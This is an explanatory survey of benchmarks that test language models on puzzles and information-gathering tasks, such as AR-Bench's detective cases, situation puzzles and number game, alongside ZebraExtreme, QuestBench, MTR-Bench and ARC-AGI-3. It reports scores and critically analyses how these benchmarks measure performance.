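In November 2026, Skaisgiris and colleagues published ZebraExtreme, a set of 400 larger puzzles. The smallest have seven houses and five attributes, and the largest have about 10<sup>46</sup> possible grids, compared with about 10<sup>17</sup> for the largest in ZebraLogic.

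The models tested on ZebraExtreme had between 20 and 30 billion parameters and could write up to 30,720 tokens. Working alone, the instruct version of Qwen3-30B solved two puzzles and the thinking version solved five. Mistral's Magistral Small solved none. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b also solved none, because it reached the token limit on every puzzle before answering.

gpt-oss-20b did much better when it only had to translate the clues for an external solver, which then searched for the grid. This combination solved 84.75% of the puzzles. The model could therefore usually understand the clues, and the search was what defeated it. Skaisgiris and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, so it remains unknown how far into this range those models would get.

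### Irrelevant clues

A puzzle can also become harder without becoming larger. For *MultiZebraLogic*, Bruun and Smart (2025) created zebra puzzles in nine Germanic languages and added irrelevant clues, which they call red herrings. Some are general facts, such as that there are many cars on the street. Others resemble real clues but concern something outside the grid. One puzzle has a clue about where the person with a tattoo does not live, although tattoos are not among its attributes. Red herrings change neither the solution nor the number of possible grids.

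Bruun and Smart tested o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting on 100 puzzles of each size, with Danish open sandwiches in place of houses. It solved 42% of the 4×5 puzzles with five red herrings. The red herrings lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points, with a standard error of 7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 29 points. They made little difference in small puzzles, and a single red herring had hardly any effect.

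o3-mini had solved 88% of the Large puzzles in ZebraLogic at the same reasoning setting. Bruun and Smart conclude that red herrings can fully explain why their puzzles were harder, but their numbers do not support this. Adding 15 points to 42% gives 57%, and even 29 points would bring it only to 71%. The 4×5 puzzles also have one of the smallest search spaces in ZebraLogic's Large group, so they should be easier than the group's average.

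The language and the sandwich theme do not explain the rest of the gap. o3-mini solved 40% of English puzzles about houses and 33% of Danish ones, and neither result differs significantly from 42%. The real clues may partly explain the gap. MultiZebraLogic has 14 types, including some that relate three residents at once, such as a clue that the rabbit owner does not live between the coffee drinker and the juice drinker. This explanation is still a guess, because Bruun and Smart found no consistent pattern in which clue types were hardest.

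### Puzzles with no solution

Every ZebraLogic puzzle has exactly one solution, so a model never has to decide whether the clues contradict each other. In *Learning the Boundary of Solvability*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell, using 100 solvable and 100 unsolvable zebra puzzles. They also developed UnsolvableRL, a training method that gives a model one point for solving a problem or correctly identifying it as unsolvable, and deducts half a point for calling a solvable problem unsolvable. The training problems included mazes, number puzzles and competition mathematics, but no zebra puzzles.

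| Model | Solvable puzzles solved | Unsolvable puzzles recognised |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 94.5% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.1, low reasoning setting | 48.0% | 91.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2.0% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-4B after UnsolvableRL | 8.8% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B after UnsolvableRL | 5.3% | 47.3% |

The right-hand column can be misleading alone, because a model that called every puzzle unsolvable would score 100%. Qwen3-4B recognised 69% of the unsolvable puzzles but solved only 2% of the others, so it may have been quick to conclude that a puzzle had no solution. The same doubt applies to its improvement after training, although the number of puzzles it solved also rose slightly. DeepSeek-V3.2's result is more convincing because it did well on both kinds of puzzle.

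These scores are weak evidence of how the same models would do on ZebraLogic. In Skaisgiris and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B solved more than half of the ZebraLogic puzzles, even with the tight token limit. The solvable puzzles in Peng and colleagues' set may have been much harder, or the model may have wrongly answered "unsolvable" because that option was available. Gemini 3 Pro's 65% is therefore no reason to think it would score below o1's 81% on the original benchmark.

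## How does AR-Bench test a model that must ask for information?

AR-Bench gives a model 25 turns to collect the facts it lacks before it must answer. Its three tasks are detective cases, yes-or-no situation puzzles and a number-guessing game, each with 100 test instances. In 2025, GPT-4o named the right murderer in 54% of the detective cases and found the secret number in 35% of the games. The number-game result is the easiest to interpret, because anyone can calculate exactly how much each guess reveals.

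### The three tasks

The detective cases all have the same format as the Reed murder, with five suspects to question. Most of the innocent suspects lack a motive, an opportunity or access to the weapon, and one has no connection with the crime. In the Reed case, this is Samantha Greene, a research assistant. The answerer that plays Greene gets no account of the day and is told only to pick up details from the detective's questions and use them to cause confusion. The outcome score is the share of cases in which the model names the right suspect, so random guessing would score 20%.

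A situation puzzle describes a strange event, and the model has to find the explanation by asking questions. In one puzzle, a family receives a letter from a man who was officially dead and buried months earlier. The explanation is that he had faked his death to escape rival criminals and the police, and was living on a remote island. The answerer knows the whole story but may reply only "Yes", "No" or "Unknown". After its last question, the model writes out its explanation.

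The outcome score for these puzzles is a character-level F1 score, which compares the letters in the model's explanation with those in the reference explanation. Precision, *P*, is the share of the model's characters that also occur in the reference. Recall, *R*, is the share of the reference's characters that the model's text covers. The score combines them:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

This is a poor measure of whether an explanation is right. Echarghaoui, Wu and Fox (2026) point out in *BALAR*, a paper on choosing questions, that the same characters in random order would still get a perfect score. For example, "Emma faked her death" and "her death faked Emma" match completely. Any two long English texts also share many letters, so a wrong explanation can score well above zero.

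In the number game, the model must guess a four-digit code with no repeated digits, such as 0123 or 9468. After each guess, a program reports how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the code but in a different place. The outcome score is the share of games in which the model's final guess is exactly right.

### Scoring the questions

For the process score in the detective cases and situation puzzles, the generator turns facts from the hidden story into a set of key questions, which together cover the whole solution. After a given number of turns, Llama-3.1-405B judges which of them the conversation has answered. The score is

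process score = key questions answered / all key questions

The number game has no key questions. Its process score depends on how close the latest guess is to the code, with one point for each digit in the right place and half a point for each misplaced digit:

process score = (right place + ½ × misplaced) / 4

Closeness is not the same as information, however. A guess with no correct digits scores zero, but it rules out four digits at once.

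### How much a guess reveals

There are 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 = 5,040 possible codes. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, and an answer to a yes-or-no question that halves the possibilities provides one bit. Finding the code takes log<sub>2</sub> 5,040 ≈ 12.3 bits.

A first guess can have 14 different replies. The table shows how many codes fit each one.

| Digits in the right place | 0 misplaced | 1 misplaced | 2 misplaced | 3 misplaced | 4 misplaced |
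|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 360 | 1,440 | 1,260 | 264 | 9 |
| 1 | 480 | 720 | 216 | 8 | – |
| 2 | 180 | 72 | 6 | – | – |
| 3 | 24 | – | – | – | – |
| 4 | 1 | – | – | – | – |

Three digits in the right place and one misplaced is impossible, because the only place left for the fourth digit would be the correct one. The numbers are the same for every first guess. Slovesnov (2011) explains in *Search of optimal algorithms for bulls and cows game* that swapping digits and positions turns any opening guess into any other without changing the game.

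If *n*<sub>*r*</sub> codes fit reply *r*, that reply provides log<sub>2</sub>(5,040 / *n*<sub>*r*</sub>) bits. The average over all the replies, weighted by how likely they are, is

Σ<sub>*r*</sub> (*n*<sub>*r*</sub> / 5,040) · log<sub>2</sub>(5,040 / *n*<sub>*r*</sub>) ≈ 2.8 bits

At that rate, four or five guesses would provide the 12.3 bits needed. Later guesses don't all reveal the same amount, and the player still has to name the code, but the estimate is close to the true optimum. The game is an old one, known as Bulls and Cows or MOO. In *The Minimum Strategy and the Strongest Strategy of the Number Guessing Game* (1996), Tanaka used an exhaustive search to find a strategy and proved that no other has a lower average number of guesses. It needs 26,274 guesses for all 5,040 codes together, or 5.213 per game. According to Slovesnov, no strategy can always finish within six guesses, but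 some always finish within seven.

A player doesn't need an optimal strategy to win within 25 turns. Guessing any code that fits all the replies so far takes about six guesses on average, and never took more than nine in simulations. The player only has to check each new guess against the earlier replies, not calculate how much information it would provide. A model that fails after 25 turns therefore either made nearly useless guesses, averaging less than half a bit of information each, or didn't draw the right conclusions from the replies.

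### Two games by GPT-4o

Zhou and colleagues print two complete number games played by GPT-4o. The secret code in the first was 8709. The table adds a count of the codes that were still possible after each reply.

| Guess | Right place | Misplaced | Codes left | Information gained | Process score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 0 | 0 | 360 | 3.8 bits | 0% |
| 5678 | 0 | 2 | 84 | 2.1 bits | 25% |
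| 9067 | 0 | 3 | 24 | 1.8 bits | 37.5% |
| 7089 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3.6 bits | 62.5% |
| 8907 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.0 bit | 75% |
| 8709 | 4 | 0 | 1 | – | 100% |

The first reply excluded 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the code used four of the other six digits. The second showed that exactly two of 5, 6, 7 and 8 were in the code, so 0 and 9 were too. After the fourth guess, only 7890 and 8709 were possible. The first guess provided more information than any other in the game, although its process score was zero.

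Six guesses is a good result, but GPT-4o didn't play perfectly. Its fourth guess had 0 in second place and its fifth had 7 in fourth place, both of which the reply to 9067 had already ruled out. The game didn't stop after the correct guess, so GPT-4o repeated 8709 for the remaining 19 turns.

In the second game, GPT-4o lost. These were its first five guesses:

| Guess | Right place | Misplaced | Codes left |
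|---|---|---|---|
| 1234 | 1 | 0 | 480 |
| 1567 | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| 1589 | 1 | 2 | 10 |
| 1890 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1985 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

After the fourth guess, the code could only be 1058, 1905 or 1978. The fifth guess, 1985, ruled out the last two, because it would have had three digits in the right place if the code were 1905 and two if it were 1978. GPT-4o therefore had enough information after five turns to deduce that the code was 1058, but it made 20 more guesses without trying it. Eight of them were 1958, which has three digits in the right place, and one was 1951, which breaks the rules by repeating a digit. Its final answer was 1958.

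GPT-4o's guesses in this game could have led to a win on the sixth turn, only slightly slower than the optimal average, but it failed to work out what the replies meant. The prompt may have made this harder, because it ended with "Next guess:", and in both printed games GPT-4o wrote only a number each time, without visibly eliminating candidates.

### Results in 2025

The table shows the outcome scores of the eight models that Zhou and colleagues tested with zero-shot prompts, along with those of a group of undergraduate students.

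| | Detective cases (accuracy) | Situation puzzles (F1) | Number game (exact match) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 80 | 67 | 100 |
| GPT-4o | 54 | 63 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62 | 41 | 6 |
| QwQ-32B | 57 | 49 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 43 | 55 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 54 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31 | 43 | 0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 12 | 51 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 19 | 34 | 0 |

QwQ-32B, from Alibaba, is the only reasoning model in the list. Its score of 1% in the number game is surprising, since the task rewards patient elimination. A problem with the length or format of its answers might explain the score. The two Qwen-2.5 models did no better than random guessing in the detective cases. With 100 instances per task, differences of a few points between models mean little.

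The students did far better than GPT-4o in the detective cases and the number game. Zhou and colleagues call this a "demo-level" evaluation, so the human figures are only rough. In the situation puzzles, the students led GPT-4o by just four points, and Llama-3.1-70B matched their score of 67 when its prompt contained solved examples. The model may have explained the puzzles as well as the students did, but a score based on shared letters could easily miss a real difference.

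### Early gains and extra turns

Models uncovered more information in early turns than in later ones. The process score, averaged over all models and methods in the study, rose by 7.7 percentage points between turns 5 and 10 but only 2.5 between turns 20 and 25. In the detective cases, GPT-4o's score rose from 23.0% after five turns to 41.2% after ten and 51.2% after 25.

Some slowdown is normal, because even an excellent detective has less left to discover as a case goes on. The more serious problem is that GPT-4o's progress slowed when much was still undiscovered. After 25 turns, its conversations had yielded answers to only about half of the key questions in the detective cases and 44% in the situation puzzles.

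Giving Llama-3.1-70B 100 turns instead of 25 helped in only one task. Its score in the number game rose from 8% to 18%, still very low for a game that a careful player finishes in about six guesses. The situation-puzzle score hardly changed. In the detective cases, the model solved 37% with 100 turns. The paper compares this with 55% for 25 turns, but its main results list 40% for the same model and prompt, and 55% for a prompt with solved examples and instructions. The drop was therefore probably about three points rather than 18.

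The extra questions in the detective cases uncovered more evidence. The process score rose from 42.0% after 20 turns to 56.2% after 50, then stopped rising. But the model solved no more cases, so missing evidence can't have been its only problem.

### Prompting, search and training

Zhou and colleagues also tried several ways of improving the questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-70B.

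| Method | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Number game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot prompt | 40 | 54 | 8 |
| Solved examples in the prompt | 61 | 67 | 9 |
| Solved examples and instructions | 55 | 67 | 10 |
| Tree of thoughts | 40 | 52 | 14 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59 | 50 | 0 |
| Direct preference optimization | 53 | 47 | 6 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude in the abstract that advanced strategies bring "only modest gains". That is true of the number game, which no method came close to solving, but it is too negative about the detective cases, where solved examples alone added 21 points. The detailed instructions brought no gain beyond that of the examples.

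In AR-Bench's version of tree of thoughts, a search method, the model proposed three questions per turn and a checking procedure selected one. The procedure favoured guesses with more correct digits in the number game and questions answered "yes" in the situation puzzles. Both criteria tend to confirm the model's current hypothesis. But a "no" can be as informative as a "yes", and a guess with no correct digits, such as the 1234 that opened GPT-4o's winning game, can be the most useful.

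The two training methods used questions from such searches. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model to imitate questions that had raised the process score, while direct preference optimization trained it to prefer them to questions that had not. Fine-tuning doubled the smaller Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in the detective cases, from 31% to 62%, but the model uncovered fewer of the facts considered important, and its process score fell from 43.0% to 34.8%. GPT-4o-mini was also more accurate than GPT-4o in these cases but had a lower process score. The key questions evidently don't reliably identify what a model needs to know to name the murderer.

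Two methods designed for active reasoning did no better. Proactive chain-of-thought, which has the model plan its questions using a set of strategies, raised Llama-3.1-8B's situation-puzzle score from 43 to 47 and left its other scores unchanged. Uncertainty of thoughts, which simulates possible answers to find the question that would reduce uncertainty most, lowered the same model's detective score from 31% to 10%. Some of these differences are too small to interpret, because changing only the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, moved the model's situation-puzzle score between 31 and 43.

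### What went wrong

Zhou and colleagues sorted the failures of two models by type of error. A failure could show both types, so the percentages for a task can add up to more than 100.

| Task | Error | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detective cases | Asked about the wrong period | 10% | 31% |
| Detective cases | Overlooked evidence | 61% | 15% |
| Situation puzzles | Overlooked evidence | 36% | 44% |
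| Situation puzzles | Made unsupported assumptions | 90% | 72% |
| Number game | Misunderstood the replies | 78% | 61% |
| Number game | Did not find the place of a correct digit | 81% | 55% |

The figures for the number game are consistent with the lost game above, in which GPT-4o correctly identified the positions of 5 and 8 but kept 9 in second place and never moved 0 there.

The detective cases are harder to judge, because some errors may come from the cases themselves. The prompt for the Reed case gives the time of the murder as "Evening", so GPT-4o asked three suspects about that evening. But in the murderer's account, the killing happened at 4:30 in the afternoon, so a detective who trusted the prompt would ask about the wrong hours.

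In the same case, GPT-4o accused the wrong suspect. Evelyn Carter, the murderer, told it that she had been in the library with Reed and had left at around 4:30 after a heated debate. Yet GPT-4o wrote in its conclusion that there was no evidence of her being present at the time of the murder, and it accused Henry Collins, a collector of rare artifacts.

### Asking or concluding?

Zhou and colleagues gave five models the same records of questions and answers from games played by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B, to separate poor questions from poor reasoning about the answers. The five models only had to write the final answer, which turns the second half of the task into passive reasoning, although the records may not contain everything needed for the solution.

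| Model that gave the answer | Detective, 70B record | Detective, 405B record | Situation, 70B record | Situation, 405B record | Number, 70B record | Number, 405B record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41 | 47 | 34 | 29 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 42 | 44 | 48 | 42 | 7 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 52 | 46 | 48 | 50 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53 | 51 | 37 | 39 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 46 | 52 | 50 | 48 | 8 | 13 |

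In the situation puzzles, scores depended more on which model wrote the answer than on which had asked the questions. When different models answered from the same record of questions, their F1 scores varied by 16 to 21 points, while switching records changed no model's score by more than six points. Part of the variation between models may reflect writing style, since F1 depends on the length and wording of the explanation.

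The number game shows the opposite pattern. GPT-4o solved 35% of the games when it made its own guesses, but only 8% and 13% when it worked from the Llama models' records. All five models scored almost the same when they worked from the same records.

The experiment doesn't establish that the Llama models' guesses revealed too little, because all five models may have been equally bad at using the replies. In GPT-4o's lost game, the first five replies identified the code, and GPT-4o still got it wrong. A short program could settle the matter by counting how many codes fit each game's record. If only one fits, the guesses were sufficient and the model drew the wrong conclusion from the replies.

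The results on the detective cases show no clear pattern. Llama-3.1-8B scored 31% with its own questions and 41% and 47% with those of the larger models, which suggests that its questions were partly responsible for its low score. But Llama-3.1-405B did better with the 70B model's questions than with its own.

### How reliable is the answerer?

A model can also fail because it received a wrong answer to its question. Llama-3.1-405B plays the suspects in the detective cases and answers the yes-or-no questions in the situation puzzles. To check its reliability, Zhou and colleagues answered 200 of GPT-4o's situation-puzzle questions by hand. Llama-3.1-405B matched 96% of their answers, more than any of the other six models they tried.

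That still means an average of one wrong answer in every 25-question game. If the errors were independent, the chance of a game without any would be

0.96<sup>25</sup> ≈ 0.36

Only about 36% of games would then be free of errors. The true share is probably higher, because errors are likely to cluster in puzzles with vague stories. A wrong answer about a minor detail does less damage, but a false "no" to the decisive question could mislead even a perfect reasoner.

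The answerer is less reliable with questions from people. On TurtleBenchmark, a set of similar puzzles with questions from human players, Llama-3.1-405B was right about 85% of the time at best. At that rate, fewer than 2% of 25-question games would be error-free, again assuming that errors are independent. In one TurtleBenchmark puzzle, passengers push a man out of a hot-air balloon that has run out of fuel. The benchmark marks "Yes" as the correct reply to the suggestion that the balloon malfunctioned, though that is debatable. Zhou and colleagues suggest that AR-Bench is easier for the answerer because models ask more straightforward questions. A future model that asks subtler questions might therefore receive worse answers.

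Neither figure covers the detective cases, in which the answerer writes whole sentences and can invent facts. In the Reed case, for example, Greene, the suspect instructed to cause confusion, claimed to have overheard something about "the manuscript", and GPT-4o's next nine questions were all about manuscripts. When GPT-4o asked Collins, the answerer replied that Collins had discussed a rare manuscript with Reed, and later added that Reed had called it a forgery. Collins's written account mentions artifacts but no manuscript. GPT-4o then accused Collins, partly because of a heated discussion about this manuscript.

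The answerer may have invented the manuscript by mistake, or it may have been following an instruction to mislead. Either way, GPT-4o had no way to check. The number game avoids this problem because a program calculates every reply from fixed rules.

### Choosing questions by expected information

The calculation for the first guess in the number game can also be used to choose questions in a conversation. Echarghaoui and colleagues built BALAR, a program that controls a language model and chooses its questions by how much information they are likely to provide. It requires no additional training.

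Before the conversation starts, the language model lists the main unknowns and their possible values. It labels each value as likely, neutral or unlikely, proposes questions, and rates how well each possible answer would fit each value. The program converts these labels into probabilities. For every question, it then calculates the expected information

*I*(*θ*; *Y*) = *H*(*θ*) − Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) *H*(*θ* | *y*)

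*θ* stands for the unknowns, *Y* for the answer to the question, and *H* for uncertainty. The formula subtracts the average uncertainty after the answer from the uncertainty before it. For the opening guess in the number game, it gives the same 2.8 bits as before.

The program asks the question with the highest value and updates the probabilities after the answer. If the remaining questions are unlikely to reduce the uncertainty enough in the turns left, the language model adds another unknown and new questions about it. This matters in a detective case, where the model may not have thought of the real motive at first.

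With Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B as its language model, BALAR scored 14.6% higher than the best competing method in the detective cases and 38.5% higher in the situation puzzles. These gains are relative, so 14.6% would raise a score of 40% to about 46%. BALAR did not come first in the situation puzzles when it used the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, which may have been too weak to supply sensible labels.

The gains also depend on BALAR's settings, which Echarghaoui and colleagues chose using results on the full test set. When they chose the settings on one half of the instances and tested on the other, BALAR beat the best competitor in four of six comparisons, which covered two language models on the two AR-Bench tasks and a set of medical cases. They tested the question-picking rule directly only on the medical cases. BALAR solved 67.9% of these with the rule, 61.4% when the language model picked the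 questions and 52.1% when questions were picked at random.

With a limit of ten questions, BALAR had the following scores:

| Language model | Detective cases | Situation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 46% | 52% |
| QwQ-32B | 51% | 71% |

The reasoning model, QwQ-32B, did clearly better on the situation puzzles, but the five-point difference on the detective cases could be chance. Neither column is comparable with the 2025 results, because Echarghaoui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B as the answerer and scored the situation puzzles by whether the explanation matched the reference in meaning. They did not test the number game, where a program that calculated the expected information could also find the code without a language model.

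### Training models not to get stuck

Zou, Chen and colleagues (2025) try to explain why models keep asking useless questions in *Reducing Belief Deviation in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM Agents*. In their account, a model's understanding of the problem gradually drifts from the facts until new answers no longer correct it, and the model starts to repeat itself. This description fits GPT-4o well, since it wasted 20 guesses after it could have worked out the answer, 1058.

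Such games also pose a problem for reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a loss can penalize every move in the game. Training would then penalize GPT-4o's first five guesses, which were enough to identify the code, along with the 20 that followed.

Zou and colleagues propose a method called T<sup>3</sup>, which ends a training game when the model stops making progress. In a task like the number game, a program can measure progress by counting the codes still possible. For other tasks, the researchers use simpler signs that progress has stopped, such as repeated questions. Across five tasks from AR-Bench and another collection of puzzles, T<sup>3</sup> improved results by up to 30 points over the same training without it and used up to 34% fewer tokens. The researchers adapted some of the tasks for training, so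 their scores are not comparable with the original ones either. But the size of the gains suggests that fine-tuning gave weak results in 2025 because of the training method as well as the difficulty of the tasks.

Nobody seems to have published AR-Bench scores for the leading models of 2026. Those models would probably do much better than GPT-4o in the number game, because eliminating codes is like solving a small ZebraLogic puzzle, which reasoning models now do reliably, though QwQ-32B's score of 1% is a reason for some caution. The other two tasks are harder to predict, since a model that draws every correct conclusion from the answers still has to think of the right question.

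## What do other interactive tests add, and how do current models score?

In ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, the leading models scored below 1% in March 2026 and close to 100% by November. Part of that rise came from a change in how testers ran the models. The other interactive tests have much lower published scores, but most of those scores are for models from 2024 and 2025. Each of these tests isolates a skill that AR-Bench combines with others, such as choosing a question or using the replies.

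### Choosing the missing fact

*QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) removes one fact from a solvable logic, planning or school arithmetic problem and asks the model which question would supply it. The model picks from a list that includes the option "No questions needed".

QuestBench treats each problem as a constraint satisfaction problem with one target variable, such as the number of eggs that Janet has left. A problem is underspecified if the known values and constraints do not determine the target. QuestBench uses the simplest case, in which learning one more value determines it. If several values are missing, a solver that asks good questions eventually reaches this case, so Li, Kim and Wang regard accuracy on it as an upper limit for harder cases.

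The planning part uses Blocksworld and asks for the shortest plan. PlanBench's example with the orange and red blocks shows how this works if the prompt leaves out the position of the yellow block. The red block is on the blue one, the blue and orange blocks are on the table, and nothing is on top of red or yellow. The goal is again to have orange on red. Yellow could be in either of two places:

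| Position of the yellow block | Shortest plan | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| On the table | Pick up orange, stack it on red | 2 |
| On the orange block | Unstack yellow, put it down, pick up orange, stack it on red | 4 |

"Is the yellow block on the orange block?" is a correct question to ask because either answer determines the plan. "Is the red block on the table?" is useless because the prompt already implies the answer. The model also can't default to the longer plan, because unstacking yellow from orange is illegal if yellow is on the table.

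The real planning problems have four to seven blocks and an average of 46 options. The table shows the percentage of correct choices with zero-shot prompts, along with the results of a conventional search program.

| Model or program | Logic | Planning | Arithmetic in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9 | 42.3 | 91.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4 | 47.3 | 84.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | 7.5 | 91.3 |
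| GPT-4o | 27.4 | 24.5 | 86.8 |
| Breadth-first search to depth 10 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 100 |

The arithmetic problems have only 3.5 variables on average, so there are few wrong questions to choose.

Li, Kim and Wang also tested whether models chose the wrong question because they couldn't solve the underlying problems. They restored the missing fact, kept only the problems that a model could then solve, and measured how often it had chosen the right question for those. Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking could solve 4,273 of the 7,500 planning problems, but it chose the right question for only 53.8% of those. It could solve all 1,150 logic problems, but chose the right question for only 37.4%.

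The logic result is weaker evidence than it looks. The restored problems are true-or-false questions, and a model passed if it got at least one version of a problem right, so guessing would often have been enough. The planning result is more informative, but choosing the question may take more search than solving the restored problem. To choose the question, the model has to compare the shortest plans for several possible starting positions, whereas the restored problem has one starting position and accepts any valid plan.

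QuestBench tests only the first half of active reasoning, which is choosing what to ask. The prompt contains everything needed to work out the right question, and the model never receives a reply. The model also picks from a list of options, so it doesn't have to word the question well, which GPT-4o had trouble doing in AR-Bench's Reed case.

### Replies from a fixed program

*MTR-Bench* (Li, Bao and colleagues, 2025) tests whole conversations without using a second language model to answer the tested model's queries. It has 40 tasks, many based on problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. Each task has 30 instances at each of three difficulty levels, for 3,600 in total. A generator creates the instances, and a program called the monitor checks the format of each query, calculates the reply and ends the conversation when the model succeeds or runs out of turns.

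In "Find the Impostors", the model has to identify the impostors in a group of players. It names three players at a time, and the monitor replies 1 if most of the three are impostors and 0 otherwise. Suppose there are six players, of whom the first four are impostors. A query about players 1, 2 and 5 returns 1, and a query about players 1, 5 and 6 returns 0. The second query only replaces player 2 with player 6, so player 2 must be an impostor and player 6 must not be. It also follows that exactly one of players 1 and 5 is an impostor, so a good next query would separate those two.

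The tasks fall into four classes. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini, which had the highest average of the 25 models in the results table.

| Class | Example | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information probing | Identify the impostors | 60.3% | 28.2% |
| Dynamic adaptation | Guess a password that changes by a known rule after each wrong guess | 40.3% | 17.1% |
| State operation | Cross a maze without knowing what the controls do | 38.6% | 20.2% |
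| Strategic gaming | Beat an opponent in a board game | 85.0% | 59.2% |
| Average | | 56.1% | 31.2% |

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 48.6% on the easy level and 29.2% on the hard one, while GPT-4o averaged 28.5% and 12.1%. The high scores in strategic gaming are the weakest evidence of active reasoning, because the model mainly has to respond to an opponent that moves at random. Li, Bao and colleagues set the difficulty levels by checking how many problems o3-mini could solve, so the levels are relative to that model.

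QwQ-32B won only 1% of AR-Bench's number games but solved 53.6% of the easy information-probing problems. Although the tasks differ, a model that can solve over half of those problems should not fail almost every number game. The length or format of its answers now looks like a more probable cause of the 1% score.

*AQA-Bench* (Yang, Zhao and Xie, 2025) tests models on tasks for which a textbook algorithm gives a good strategy. In one, the model guesses a secret number and learns whether that number is higher or lower than its guess. In the others, it explores a graph, a network of points joined by lines, and sees a point's connections only after reaching it. The instructions for these tasks specify either depth-first search, which follows one path as far as possible before backing up, or breadth-first search, which visits the nearest points first. Story versions about a witch's gold coins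 and a system of caves leave the model to work out a suitable method.

The standard number game has 32,768 possible secrets. Since 32,768 is 2<sup>15</sup>, halving the range each time takes about 15 guesses, and the model gets 20. AQA-Bench gives a goal score for how close the model came to the secret and a policy score for how quickly it got there. For guesses *g*<sub>*i*</sub>, a secret *s* and a range of *R* numbers, the policy score is the total error

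Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*g*<sub>*i*</sub> − *s*| / *R*

Lower scores are better. Like AR-Bench's process score, this score rewards guesses for being close to the answer instead of for how much information they provide. If the secret is 6 in a range from 1 to 8, a player who halves the range guesses 4 and then 6, for a total error of 2/8. A player who guesses 7, 5 and 6 gets the same score despite needing an extra turn.

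According to the 2024 preprint by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo reached the goal in nearly every case, while the downloadable models of the time did much worse. So even an early model could gather information efficiently when it knew a standard procedure. Little of that ability carried over to AR-Bench's number game, where GPT-4o had to devise the strategy itself and played poorly.

In AQA-Bench, solved examples from other games sometimes lowered scores because models imitated the examples too closely. A few good opening moves in the current game helped small models much more. Yang and colleagues conclude that weak models lag largely because they start badly. In AR-Bench's detective cases, by contrast, examples had been the most effective remedy.

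### Marking a story

Rule-based replies work only when a program can represent everything the model might ask. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What to Ask Next*, return to situation puzzles, also known as turtle soup puzzles. Their TurtleSoup-Bench has 400 puzzles in Chinese, each with an English translation. They took 300 from puzzle websites and had experts write the other 100 to avoid contamination. The tested model can ask up to 30 questions, and a language model again answers them.

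The marking addresses the main weakness of AR-Bench's letter-based score. A language model splits the true story into points of logic and important details, then judges how well the tested model's account matches them in meaning. It also compares the final summary with the whole story. The overall score is

0.3 × logic + 0.3 × details + 0.4 × conclusion

All three parts score the model's conclusions at the end, not the questions it asked, although Zhou, Wu and colleagues describe the first two as measures of the reasoning process and the third as a measure of the result. A model that guessed the story after two questions could get the same logic score as one that needed 30. AR-Bench's process score, which counts the key questions that a conversation has answered, comes closer to measuring the questioning.

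Four experienced players solved the Chinese puzzles, and the same program marked their summaries. Their averages ranged from 68 to 75 across six types of story. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model overall, scored 55 to 63 in Chinese but only 28 to 40 in English. The players did not attempt the English versions, so it is unclear how much of that drop is due to lost wordplay and cultural references rather than to the model.

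The set-up both helped and hindered the models. The answerer marked replies that touched on a key clue, which signalled that the model's question was relevant. Without these hints, DeepSeek-R1's score on the expert-written puzzles fell from 57.1 to 46.7. But each model also acted as its own answerer, so a model that misread the story gave itself false answers. In one puzzle, the narrator promises to bring help to colleagues trapped in the desert, but the boss prevents it and the colleagues die. The questioner asked whether the broken promise had directly harmed them. The answerer wrongly said no and marked the reply as a key clue.

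The scores therefore mix skill at asking with skill at answering. DeepSeek-R1 was both the judge and one of the models tested, and each model played every puzzle only once. The 13-point gap between Claude and the experts is probably real, but small differences between models are not reliable.

*When Seeing Is not Enough* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces GuessBench, which applies the same idea to images. The model must gather evidence and then pick a target image from a set of candidates. The 20 models tested did much worse than in a passive version, and had particular trouble with fine visual detail and with deciding when they had enough evidence.

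### Games without instructions

All of these tests give the model a stated goal, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduces a collection of small computer games with no stated rules or goal. The foundation's two earlier benchmarks, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, show the solver a few pairs of coloured grids and ask for the rule that connects them. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* page describes these as measures of "passive fluid intelligence", since the solver has all the evidence from the start.

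Each turn of an ARC-AGI-3 game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press one of five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Players can learn what these actions do only by trying them. The first level is an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, and checked that random play would almost never solve a level after the first.

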